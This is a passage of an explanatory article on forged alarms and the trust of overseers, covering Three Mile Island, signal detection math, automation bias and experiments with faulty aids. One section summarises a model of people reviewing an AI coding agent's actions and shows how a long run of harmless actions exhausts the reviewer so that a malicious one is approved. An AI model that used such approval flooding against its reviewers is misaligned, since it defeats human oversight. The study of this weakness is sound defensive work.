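# Faked safety signals and the trust of people who oversee AI and other automated systems

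## What overseers see, and the ways it can be wrong

An overseer is a person whose job is to watch an automated system and step in when it goes wrong. Control-room operators, pilots, baggage screeners and people who supervise AI software are all overseers, and most of them watch safety signals rather than the system itself. These signals are alarms, status lights, scores, and approval prompts that require a person's permission before an AI agent (software that carries out tasks by itself) takes an action. A safety signal can be wrong because something broke. It is a forged signal if somebody outside the system made it wrong on purpose.

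The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, defines human oversight in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system's operation, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Some laws now require these tasks, and each depends on accurate information about what the system is doing.

### The light at Three Mile Island

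On 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps that fed water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, and the pressure rose. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure, opened as designed to let steam out. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, once the pressure had fallen, but it stuck open.

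The operators could not see the valve from the control room because it was inside a sealed concrete building. They relied on an indicator light, which worked as wired but showed the electrical command sent to the valve rather than the valve's position. When the light showed that the command to close had been sent, the operators assumed the valve was shut. According to the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, the plant staff did not know that cooling water was pouring out of the valve as steam.

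The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of water, over a third of the cooling system's capacity, escaped through the valve and a drain line. As much as two-thirds of the reactor core may have been uncovered before 7 a.m.

Other instruments could have shown that the light was wrong. One emergency procedure listed a temperature of 200°F in the pipe below the valve as a sign that the valve was open, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. But the pipe had run hot for some time because of a small leak, and the shift supervisor attributed the reading to heat left over from the valve's normal opening. At eleven minutes past the hour, an alarm signaled high water in the sump of the reactor building, another symptom of a leak. It came amid about a hundred alarms that had gone off within minutes. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission,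 which investigated the accident, that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit.

The light was one of several causes. The operators' training had not prepared them for this kind of accident, and the written procedure for a stuck valve did not explain that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed a backup valve. Still, the case shows that an overseer's belief about a piece of equipment depends on a wire or sensor, a display, and the overseer's reading of that display. A fault at any of these points can make the belief wrong, even when the others work normally.

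### Four cases and two errors

Danger is either present or absent, and the signal for it is either present or absent. That gives four cases.

| | Danger | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| Danger signal | Correct alarm | False alarm |
| Sign of safety, or silence | False all-clear | Correct all-clear |

The light at Three Mile Island gave a false all-clear, and a silent alarm can do the same. In 2016 a Tesla in its autopilot mode failed to detect a white truck crossing the road against a bright sky, so it could not warn the driver about the truck, and the crash was fatal. Researchers usually call a false all-clear from a silent alarm a "miss". Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, use "miss" for a road hazard that arrives with no warning sound and "false alarm" for a warning sound with no hazard. They also studied warnings that came too early or too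 late. The table has no cell for these, but a late alarm is in effect a false all-clear until it sounds.

Anyone who designs an alarm has to trade missed dangers against false alarms. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, built two warning aids on signal detection theory, the standard model of how to tell a signal from background noise. In this model, a sensor's readings form two overlapping bell curves, one for safe conditions and one with a higher average for dangerous conditions. The distance between the curves, written d′, measures how well the device can tell the conditions apart. Lowering the threshold at which the alarm sounds catches more dangers but produces more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Only a larger d′ reduces both errors at once. When safe and dangerous cases were equally common,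 the better of the two aids (d′ of 2.6) gave correct cues nine times in ten and the weaker one (d′ of 1.05) seven times in ten.

Most safety equipment has a low threshold for sounding an alarm. Its designers accept many needless alarms to miss as few real dangers as possible, which Wiczorek and Meyer call the fail-safe approach. Overseers in most safety-critical workplaces therefore learn from experience that an alarm is usually false, especially where real danger is rare.

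### Faults and forgeries

Both bell curves describe chance. In this model, an error is a reading that happens to land on the wrong side of the threshold, and it is no more likely to occur at the worst possible moment than at any other. Much of safety engineering relies on a similar assumption. If each of two sensors gives a false all-clear once in a thousand demands, independently of the other, both will do so together about once in a million demands, so a second sensor seems well worth adding.

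A forger chooses the moment, perhaps a shift change or a storm, and the signal, perhaps the one the overseer trusts most, so forged readings don't follow either curve. The one-in-a-million figure applies to parts that wear out independently, not to a person who can reach both sensors or the one screen that shows both readings. From ten thousand correct readings, an engineer can estimate how often a sensor breaks, but not how often someone will forge its output, because a forger may have had no reason to act until now.

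The EDPS touches on the difference between faults and forgeries when it notes that self-driving cars may depend on road markings and signs that are missing, damaged or "intentionally manipulated". Routine repairs deal with markings lost or damaged through weather and neglect, but a person who wants the car to misread the road can tamper with them again after a repair. The car's camera may record much the same picture in either case. An overseer often cannot tell at the time whether a wrong signal is a fault or a forgery, and may find out only through an investigation.

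Forgery in this sense is the work of an outsider, meaning someone who has no authority over the system but can still influence what it senses, reads or displays. A person who paints over a lane marking influences what a car senses, a person who plants false text in a document influences what an AI agent reads, and an intruder who alters a control-room screen influences what the system displays. Anyone without authority is an outsider regardless of distance or access, so a thief with a contractor's password still counts as one. The definition excludes the designer who chooses a misleading indicator, the operator who falsifies a log, and the worker who hangs a maintenance tag over an indicator light, as also happened at Three Mile Island. It excludes an AI system that misreports its own conduct without an outsider's help.

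### Who or what reads the signal

Machines also act on signals, and at Three Mile Island they did so without anyone deciding that they should. The plant's safety system shut down the turbine within seconds. Eight seconds after the first pump failed, the reactor's control rods dropped to stop the nuclear reaction. Two minutes in, as the pressure fell sharply, two emergency pumps started and began pushing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the cooling system.

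The water level in the pressurizer was rising, and the operators had been trained to fear an overfull system. About two and a half minutes after the emergency pumps started, an operator shut one pump down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The level was rising because of water added earlier and, before long, because steam bubbles in the reactor were pushing water up into the pressurizer. The automatic system had responded correctly to the pressure, and the operators were wrong to override it because of the level.

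In the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, it was the machine that acted wrongly. MCAS, the flight software, moved the aircraft's stabilizer without a command from the pilots and at times pushed the nose down unexpectedly. According to the EDPS, the pilots had little training on the system and little insight into it, and they hesitated or struggled to override it. No outsider forged anything in either case, but the cases show the two targets a forger has.

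A machine with a fixed threshold responds the same way every time its input crosses the threshold, often before anyone can object. A person is slower and harder to predict, but can look at a second gauge, call a colleague or notice that the timing is odd. As the EDPS points out, these checks depend on having time and a display that supports a quick check. In many systems, the machine acts first and a person then reviews what happened. A forged input may then cause a real automatic shutdown, and the overseer, who sees the shutdown but not the forgery, has what looks like good evidence of danger.

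### How people respond to signals

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, defines trust as the attitude that an automated agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Over-trust is trust that exceeds the system's accuracy. A nurse who treats a heart monitor as infallible over-trusts it if it misses one dangerous rhythm in twenty. Forgery makes over-trust harder to measure. The monitor may deserve the nurse's trust for years but deserve none on the day someone tampers with it, so its average accuracy over the whole period would be misleading both for the normal days and for the day of the tampering.

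Trust is a state of mind, so researchers can only infer it. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* argues for studying two kinds of observable behaviour instead, compliance and reliance. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) is an early statement of the distinction. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, as when a hotel guest leaves the building because the fire bell rings. Reliance means not checking or acting while the alarm is silent, as when the guest stays asleep because no bell has rung.

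Compliance and reliance are easy to measure separately. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* measures compliance as the share of machine-flagged bags that the human screener rejects, and reliance as the share of machine-cleared bags that the screener passes. If the machine flags 50 bags and the screener rejects 40, compliance is 80%. A forger needs compliance to make people stop work or leave a building, and reliance to hide a danger.

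Both behaviours are sensible when the alarm is good, but they become errors when the signal is wrong. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives examples from the cockpit. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated cue, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because an automated checklist recommends it. An omission error is failing to act because no cue appeared, as when a pilot doesn't correct a drift in altitude because no alert has sounded.

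Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of checking other available evidence. In the engine example, that evidence is on the cockpit's other instruments. The term applies only when such evidence exists. Jovchevski and his co-authors note that a pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction has not shown automation bias if nothing in the cockpit contradicts it. A forger who controls every instrument in view therefore deceives the overseer without relying on any bias, and training against bias would not have helped.

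Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has worked well so far. A technician who should check a dependable pump controller every ten minutes, but after a quiet year checks it once an hour, has become complacent. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) adds the condition that the reduced monitoring must lead to a failure of performance. Researchers disagree about whether complacency is distinct from automation bias. Some stress that the two have different causes, while others attribute both to the same lapses of attention and judgement, and Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably. The distinction is useful for forged signals because complacency sets in before the wrong signal arrives, while automation bias is a response to the signal or to its absence.

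### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and his co-authors distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the cue without looking at the contrary evidence. In the strong form, the person looks at the evidence and follows the cue anyway. These forms match two rival explanations of the bias. One is that people use the cue as a shortcut to save mental effort, which accounts for not looking. The other is that people over-trust the machine, which can account for following the cue even after looking.

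Their example of the weak form is an experiment by Lyell and colleagues in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated electronic system. When the system's advice was wrong, commission errors in the simpler scenarios rose by 65.8% and omission errors by 33.3%, compared with no advice. One reason the experimenters gave was that students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

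Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts abandoned their own assessment for a conflicting one from the AI. Switching improved the result 29 times. In the other 38 cases, about 7% of all assisted estimates, the expert replaced a correct assessment with an incorrect one from the AI. Time pressure did not make these harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

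One objection is that these experts may have been rational. The experiment did not control for their confidence, and a doctor who is unsure of an estimate and has seen the software do well has a reason to defer to it. On this view, the only true cases of over-trust would be people who feel certain that the machine is wrong and obey it anyway, and there may be no such people. Jovchevski and his co-authors answer that over-trust depends on whether reliance matches the system's real abilities, regardless of the user's confidence. They imagine a loan officer who is unsure about an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income, and who knows that the scoring software learned from data with few such applicants. If the officer still accepts the software's high-risk label because of its general record, low confidence does not excuse the decision.

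The answer works for the loan officer, who knew of the specific weakness. It works less well for the pathologists, since nothing indicates that they could have told the 38 harmful switches from the 29 helpful ones at the time. Another experiment that the same authors cite supports it better. Klingbeil and colleagues had people play a game of trust with strangers. Each player first judged from the other's record whether that person was likely to cooperate. Among players who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated after advice to do so that was labeled as coming from an AI. The same advice under a human expert's name had no significant effect. Low confidence alone would not explain why only the AI label changed people's choices. However, the players were deciding about strangers rather than alarms, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a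 control room.

An overseer with the weak form of the bias might catch a forged signal if prompted to check a second instrument, but one with the strong form may still trust the forged signal even with a second instrument in plain view. Researchers have little evidence on which form causes most commission errors.

The crew at Three Mile Island is hard to place in either group. They had seen the pipe temperature, so they had not neglected to look. They also had not set it aside in favour of the light, because they had an innocent explanation that made the two readings agree. Jovchevski and his co-authors count evidence as accessible only if a person with the expertise of the role could recognise it as contradictory, and they exclude cases where the workload makes that unreasonable. The crew were poorly trained and faced about a hundred alarms, so they may fall outside the definition.

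## What theory predicts when a signal can be faked

### What an alarm is worth

An overseer who hears an alarm needs to know how likely the danger is to be real. Signal detection theory gives part of the answer by describing a detector with two rates. The hit rate is the share of dangers that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe periods in which it sounds.

Neither rate gives the alarm's positive predictive value, the share of alarms that mark a real danger. That also depends on the base rate, which is how often the danger occurs. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines the three:

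P(danger given an alarm) = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [(hit rate × base rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

Suppose a pump overheats in one hour out of every 1,000. Its alarm sounds in 95% of those hours and in 1% of safe hours. In 1,000 hours the overseer can expect 0.95 real alarms and 9.99 false ones, so about 8.7% of the alarms are real.

This is a good detector, with a d′ of about 4, compared with 2.6 for the better warning aid that Wiczorek and Meyer built. Most of its alarms are still false because overheating is rare. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that positive predictive value is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds. Wickens and Colcombe write in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that well over half of the conflict alarms in some air traffic control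 systems may be false. The pump's engineers could raise the threshold until half the alarms were real, but on the standard bell-curve model the alarm would then miss about 21% of overheatings instead of 5%.

### Forged alarms and forged silence

A forger can add false alarms or silence real ones. The table shows what happens to the pump's overseer if somebody forges 40 alarms per 1,000 hours or silences half of the real ones.

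| Per 1,000 hours | No forgery | 40 forged alarms | Half of real alarms silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| False alarms, forged or not | 9.99 | 49.99 | 9.99 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 8.7% | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| Overheatings without an alarm | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.525 |
| Risk in a silent hour | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.053% |

The forged alarms are easy to notice because they raise the alarm rate from about once every four days to more than once a day. The overseer may not guess the cause, but can see that something has changed and call a technician.

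The silenced alarms, however, are hard for the overseer to notice. The risk in a silent hour rises about tenfold, and overheatings without an alarm come about every 11 weeks instead of less than once every two years. Yet the overseer hears only half an alarm fewer per 1,000 hours. Chance alone changes the count by about three from one 1,000-hour period to the next, so the drop would take roughly 20 years of continuous records to stand out. The overseer will probably not discover the forgery until a pump is damaged.

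Forged alarms can also change what the overseer ought to do. Suppose that a shutdown always prevents the damage, and that one ignored overheating costs as much as 20 needless shutdowns. Shutting down is then the better choice whenever the chance of danger is above 5%, so the overseer should answer every alarm at 8.7% and none at 1.9%. Eight or nine forged alarms per 1,000 hours would be enough to push the chance below 5%. An overseer who then stopped responding would be acting sensibly on the evidence, and a forger who wanted the alarm ignored would succeed. If an ignored overheating costs as much as 100 needless shutdowns, the overseer should keep answering, but will shut the pump down about 51 times per 1,000 hours instead of 11, so a forger who wants to stop production succeeds.

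These calculations are based on the assumption that the forged alarms are unrelated to any real danger. That is wrong if the forger sends them to cover an attack on the pump, because danger is then more likely than usual while the forged alarms are arriving. As the alarms multiply, an overseer who knows only the alarm's past record will take them less seriously, although one who knew of the plan should take them more seriously.

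### Compliance, reliance and crying wolf

Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance matches two rows of the table. Compliance (responding to alarms) should depend on the share of alarms that are real, and reliance (trusting silence) on the risk in a silent hour. False alarms sharply reduce that share but barely affect the risk, whereas misses mainly increase the risk. Overseers who learn from experience should therefore comply less after many false alarms and rely less after many misses. Meyer treats such reasoning about the best response as only one influence on behaviour, alongside features of the task and the operator.

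Wickens and Colcombe tested the idea on student pilots, who kept a cursor on target with a joystick while watching a display for aircraft on a collision course. The alert produced equal numbers of misses and false alarms in one experiment and four false alarms for every miss in another. With more false alarms, the pilots complied less but did better at the joystick task. Their better joystick performance fits Meyer's account, since a pilot who expects the alert to catch nearly everything can stop checking the traffic display.

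The result supports the low alarm thresholds that designers of safety equipment usually choose, at least where errors come from faults. It is less reassuring about forgery, because overseers working with a low threshold learn to discount alarms and trust silence, which leaves them vulnerable if somebody silences the alarm.

The loss of compliance is called the "cry wolf" effect, after the fable of a shepherd boy whose neighbours stopped believing him. Wickens and Colcombe cite Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist who studied how strongly people fear a second threat after the first does not occur. People can also doubt the correction of a false alarm. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned residents of an incoming missile and took 38 minutes to send an all-clear. According to UCI News, the news service of the University of California, Irvine, anxiety in Twitter posts persisted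 after officials posted corrections, and some people did not know whether to believe the corrections.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of subjects answered alarms roughly as often as they expected the alarms to be true. For example, subjects who expected three in four alarms to be real answered about three in four. The other 10% answered nearly all alarms or nearly none.

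Psychologists call the majority's habit probability matching. Ellerby and Tunney note in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task* that it tends to reduce a person's total reward. If three in four alarms are real, all the alarms sound alike, and ignoring a real alarm is as bad as answering a false one, a person who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, compared with 62.5% for someone who answers a random three in four.

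Matching also changes what a forger gains from each fake. An overseer who follows the 5% rule keeps answering every alarm through the first few forgeries, then answers none after one more, whereas a matcher answers a slightly smaller share of alarms with each forgery. If matching holds for alarms as unreliable as the pump's, the 40 forgeries lower the chance that the overseer answers a real alarm from 8.7% to 1.9%.

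People may not adjust that fully, though. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* reports an experiment in which students looked for a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator. They partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to worthless ones throughout. Worthless warnings were hardest to ignore when they were built into the display the students were judging. A forged alarm may therefore still influence people long after its record has given them reason to ignore it.

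### What keeps a signal honest

So far the forger has been able to send as many fakes as they like. Signalling theory, which biologists and economists use to study communication between parties with different interests, also considers what the sender stands to lose. In its simplest form, the theory holds that a signal stays informative only if a faker would lose more than they gain by faking it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this to countries that want to reassure their rivals. A promise of restraint is credible only if even an aggressive country would lose more than it could gain by breaking it. Otherwise an aggressive country could make the same promise, wait until it was stronger and then break it.

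A fire bell that anyone can ring fails this test whenever someone would profit from an empty building. The gain from faking a signal can also grow while faking it remains just as hard. A lock that is good enough for a storeroom's alarm panel may be too weak once the owner starts keeping gold in the room.

The simple rule describes a signal that nobody has reason to fake. A signal can still work with some faking, as long as listeners do better on average by responding to it than by ignoring it. Faking can also limit itself, because the faker's expected gain is the prize multiplied by the chance that the listener responds, and that chance usually falls as fakes become more common.

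The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, shows both the limit and a way around it. Flower and two co-authors (2014) studied 64 wild drongos in the Kalahari Desert. Drongos follow other animals, such as meerkats and birds called pied babblers, and give true alarm calls when a predator approaches. The babblers and meerkats flee to cover when they hear these calls, and they can spend more time feeding because the drongo keeps watch. But when one of them finds a large piece of food, the drongo may give a false alarm and take the food the animal leaves behind. Stolen food makes up 23% of what drongos eat by weight.

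Each drongo has between 9 and 32 alarm calls. Of the 51 call types recorded in false alarms, 45 imitate the alarms of other species. When researchers played recordings to 20 babblers, the birds took longer to resume feeding after an imitated alarm than after the drongo's own. An imitation of a starling's alarm worked as well as an imitation of a babbler's.

In a second experiment, 22 babblers heard three alarm calls at 20-minute intervals. When all three calls were the same, the birds' response weakened, an effect called habituation. When the third call was of a different type, they responded as strongly as before.

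Wild drongos make use of this. In 151 repeated attempts to steal from the same target, they changed their call about three-quarters of the time. They were more likely to change it after a failed attempt, and were then more likely to get the food if they did. Flower and his co-authors caution that targets might eventually get used to a drongo's whole repertoire, and that a species able to recognise individual drongos could learn which ones to distrust.

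The babblers keep responding because ignoring an alarm can be fatal, while a needless dash for cover loses them only a meal. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* describes the false alarms as something babblers must tolerate in return for better protection from predators. The pump's overseer faced the same choice when ignoring an overheating was as bad as 100 shutdowns. Animals and people keep responding to an alarm when ignoring it could be disastrous, which also makes the alarm worth faking.

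Other animals are more selective. Siberian jays give warning calls at perched predators, and intruding neighbours sometimes fake these calls to get at food. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, played recorded warnings to breeding jays, which fled sooner and stayed away longer when the caller was a former member of their group than when it was a neighbour or a stranger. Tufted capuchin monkeys often ignore alarm calls that other monkeys give while competing for food. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, considered whether the monkeys do this by hearing small differences in the false calls or by judging the situation. An overseer can also judge a warning by small differences in the signal, the situation and who sent it, but only if the display shows where the signal came from.

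The drongo varies its false alarm calls so that its victims keep believing them. But a forger who wants an overseer to ignore an alarm would do better to repeat the same false alarm until the overseer stops responding. Forgery can therefore produce either occasional, varied false alarms or a long run of identical ones, depending on the forger's aim.

### Faking danger and faking safety

A forger can fake danger with one convincing sign that lasts until somebody reacts. But an alarm draws attention, and people who come to look will find no danger and start asking questions. Faking safety requires suppressing every sign of danger that could reach the overseer, for as long as the danger lasts, though if this works, nobody has a reason to look. A drongo can call when there is no hawk, for example, but it can't silence all the other birds that would call if a hawk came.

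How hard it is to fake an alarm or hide a danger depends on how the system combines its sensors' readings. Suppose an alarm has *n* sensors and sounds when at least *k* of them detect danger. A forger must control *k* sensors to cause a false alarm, and *n* − *k* + 1 to hide a danger that every sensor would detect.

| Rule for three sensors | Sensors needed to fake danger | Sensors needed to hide danger |
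|---|---|---|
| Any one sounds the alarm | 1 | 3 |
| Any two sound the alarm | 2 | 2 |
| All three must agree | 3 | 1 |

The number of sensors a forger must control to fake an alarm and the number needed to silence a real one always add up to *n* + 1, where *n* is the total number of sensors. With a fixed number of sensors, a rule that makes false alarms harder to forge therefore makes real alarms easier to silence, much as moving a threshold trades misses against false alarms. Adding sensors can make both harder if the forger can't reach them all through a shared cable or screen. A fail-safe design, in which any one sensor can sound the alarm, is the easiest to trigger falsely and the hardest to silence.

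A forger who can't silence an alarm may still be able to set off enough false alarms that the overseer stops responding or turns down the alarm's sensitivity, as some pilots have done in simulator experiments. If the pump's overseer chose the stricter threshold described earlier, the risk in a silent hour would roughly quadruple. The forged alarms might continue anyway, because a forger can often produce a reading high enough to cross any threshold.

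### Floods and limited attention

The pump's overseer had time to consider every alarm. Two models describe overseers who don't.

*RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) models the analysts who watch security alerts for an industrial control system. The attacker sets off many alerts with feints, which do little harm themselves, and hides real attacks among them. For example, an analyst might be working through alerts about failed logins while a reactor's temperature slowly drifts. In the model, alerts arrive at random, each takes time to inspect, and new ones can distract the analyst from the current one. As alerts pile up during an inspection, the analyst's stress rises and, beyond some point, the analyst works less efficiently.

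In the simplest version, an analyst drops the current alert whenever a new one appears. If alerts arrive at an average rate β and an inspection takes time *d*, the chance of finishing it is e^(−βd). With an alert every 10 seconds on average and inspections of 20 seconds, βd is 2 and the analyst finishes about 14% of inspections. The chance depends only on the product βd, so doubling the alert rate lowers it as much as doubling the inspection time.

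Huang and Zhu propose software called RADAMS that makes some alerts less noticeable while the analyst is busy. If it completely hid the next three alerts in this example, the analyst would finish about 86% of inspections, but one of the hidden alerts may be the real attack. In simulations, the best policy reduced expected losses by up to 20%, from $1,527 to $1,221 for the alert category that benefited most.

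Losses also depend on how much a feint costs the attacker. In simulations with a fixed attack budget, when a feint cost a tenth as much as a real attack, losses always rose with the share of feints, and above 80% feints the software no longer helped. When a feint cost half as much as a real attack, the most damaging mix was about half feints and half real attacks. Huang and Zhu based the arrival and inspection times on earlier literature, and the losses on analysts' salaries and estimated damage. They did not test the software on people.

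Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a person who reviews the actions of an AI coding agent. Software called a guard gives each action a risk score, lets low-scoring actions through and sends the rest to the reviewer. In the model, the reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of reviews exceeds their capacity. Each further review then lowers their reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. This is a simple version of approval fatigue, in which people accept requests with less and less scrutiny because there are so many.

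Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions that he had labelled by hand, most of them deliberately hard to judge.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
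| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Most of the extra actions are harmless, and reviewing them uses up attention before the dangerous ones arrive. This explains the result, which may seem odd because even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, while the guard catches none of those it lets through.

An attacker can exploit this by placing one malicious action after a long run of harmless ones. With a capacity of 25 and a guard that sends 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions give the malicious one about a 40% chance of approval. With a guard that sends only 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions, and the chance of approval reaches 80% by about 250.

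Turan states that the safest setting falls below full review because he assumed that the reviewer tires, and that he did not study real people. The flooding simulation also favours the more permissive guard, because it assumes that the malicious action always reaches the reviewer. An attacker who could make that action look routine might get it past the guard without review.

The two models differ on whether rest helps. In Huang and Zhu's model, stress depends on the alerts that arrive during the current inspection, so a quiet spell lets the analyst recover. In Turan's model, the reviewer never recovers, so 40 requests spread over a day do as much harm as 40 in ten minutes. An experiment that varied the pace of requests but kept their number fixed could show which assumption better matches how people behave.

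## Experiments on people given wrong alarms or wrong advice

Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested how people respond to wrong signals, though their experiments don't involve an attacker. An experimenter builds an aid that is wrong on chosen occasions, gives it to pilots, students or doctors, and counts how often they follow it. For the participants, this is close to forgery because someone has chosen the timing and content of the wrong signal. But they know they are in an experiment, and experimenters often warn them that the aid can be wrong.

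### Pilots and students with a faulty aid

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, studied professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most dials, on simulated flights that gave them chances to make both omission and commission errors. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, and the engine-monitoring system reported a fire that did not exist. Nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down, although the experimenters had reminded them during preparation that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

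Considering only the possible harm, the decision to shut down the engine is easy to defend. An engine fire can destroy an aircraft, while a needless shutdown usually leaves the crew able to land. The pump's overseer faced a similar choice when ignoring one overheating was as bad as 100 shutdowns. But the pilots could have glanced at the other indicators before acting. The number of shutdowns doesn't show which pilots never looked, which is the weak form of automation bias, and which looked but obeyed the message anyway.

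Pilots' accounts after the event may be unreliable. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" cues that they had expected but that had not been there. A pilot who shut down a healthy engine might therefore report, in good faith, other signs of a fire. If someone faked an alarm outside an experiment, an overseer's testimony could support it in the same way, and investigators would need recorded instrument data to establish what the displays showed.

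Another possible explanation, besides trust in the machine, is self-doubt. Aviation Today suggests that a pilot who has not been following events closely may feel behind and doubt himself before he suspects a hardware or programming error. Mosier and colleagues also tried making some pilots more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

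In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment testing whether people miss more events with an aid than without one. Skitka also describes the experiment in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

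The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

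Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. The second row of this table is the third row minus the first.

| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 52 when it failed. With those effects, it would do more harm than good once it failed on more than about one event in five, assuming the students did not become more suspicious as failures increased. In the experiment, it failed on 12 events in 100, so it helped overall. A forger who can make an aid fail at will could raise its failure rate enough to make it harmful overall.

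The students underrated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but they guessed 81%, and its instructions were right 94% of the time, but they guessed 82%. They still relied on it too much, so lowering people's opinion of an aid may do little to stop them following it. Errors were more closely related to a feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task, which correlated at 0.66 with commission errors. Skitka's table shows that students who estimated that the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, but the accompanying text states the opposite.

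Adding a second person did not measurably improve performance in a follow-up with 144 students. Some worked alone and others in pairs, with a co-pilot who helped to monitor the display while doing multiplication problems. On average, the crews missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Both experiments used students who took part for course credit and had nothing to lose by making a mistake, but the professional pilots given the false fire message did no better.

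### False alarms, misses and a robot that had failed

Theory predicts that false alarms make people respond less to alarms (compliance), while misses make them trust silence less (reliance). The student pilots whom Wickens and Colcombe tested behaved roughly that way. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found the two effects harder to separate. They had 32 undergraduates track a target while an automated aid helped them watch for system failures. The aid's misses appeared to affect only reliance, but its false alarms affected both and hurt overall performance more.

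One possible reason is that a false alarm is conspicuous, whereas a miss may go unnoticed, so false alarms do more to make people doubt the whole device. If a forger flooded an overseer with false alarms and reliance were independent of compliance, the overseer would learn to ignore the alarm but would still assume there was no danger when it was silent. If false alarms weaken both, the overseer may start checking the instruments directly, which takes time from other work but could also expose a danger the forger wanted to hide.

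People sometimes keep trusting a system after seeing it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide 26 people through a building, and for half of them it navigated badly. Minutes later the experimenters released artificial smoke and set off fire alarms, and all 26 followed the robot. In smaller follow-up trials, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants did not leave by the way they had come in.

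Some of them may have guessed that no university would put them in a real fire, and followed the robot because that seemed to be the point of the experiment. The result also seems at odds with research on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to avoid algorithms even when they outperform people. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* (2026) describes experiments in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and notes that this aversion depends strongly on the task. People in a smoky corridor may follow a robot because they have only a few seconds to decide and no other guide, whereas people choosing between two forecasts have time to compare how accurate each has been.

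### Wrong suggestions to doctors

Since about 2023, many of these experiments have used advice that came from AI or that participants believed came from AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The radiologists assigned each image a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings. The suggestions were right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

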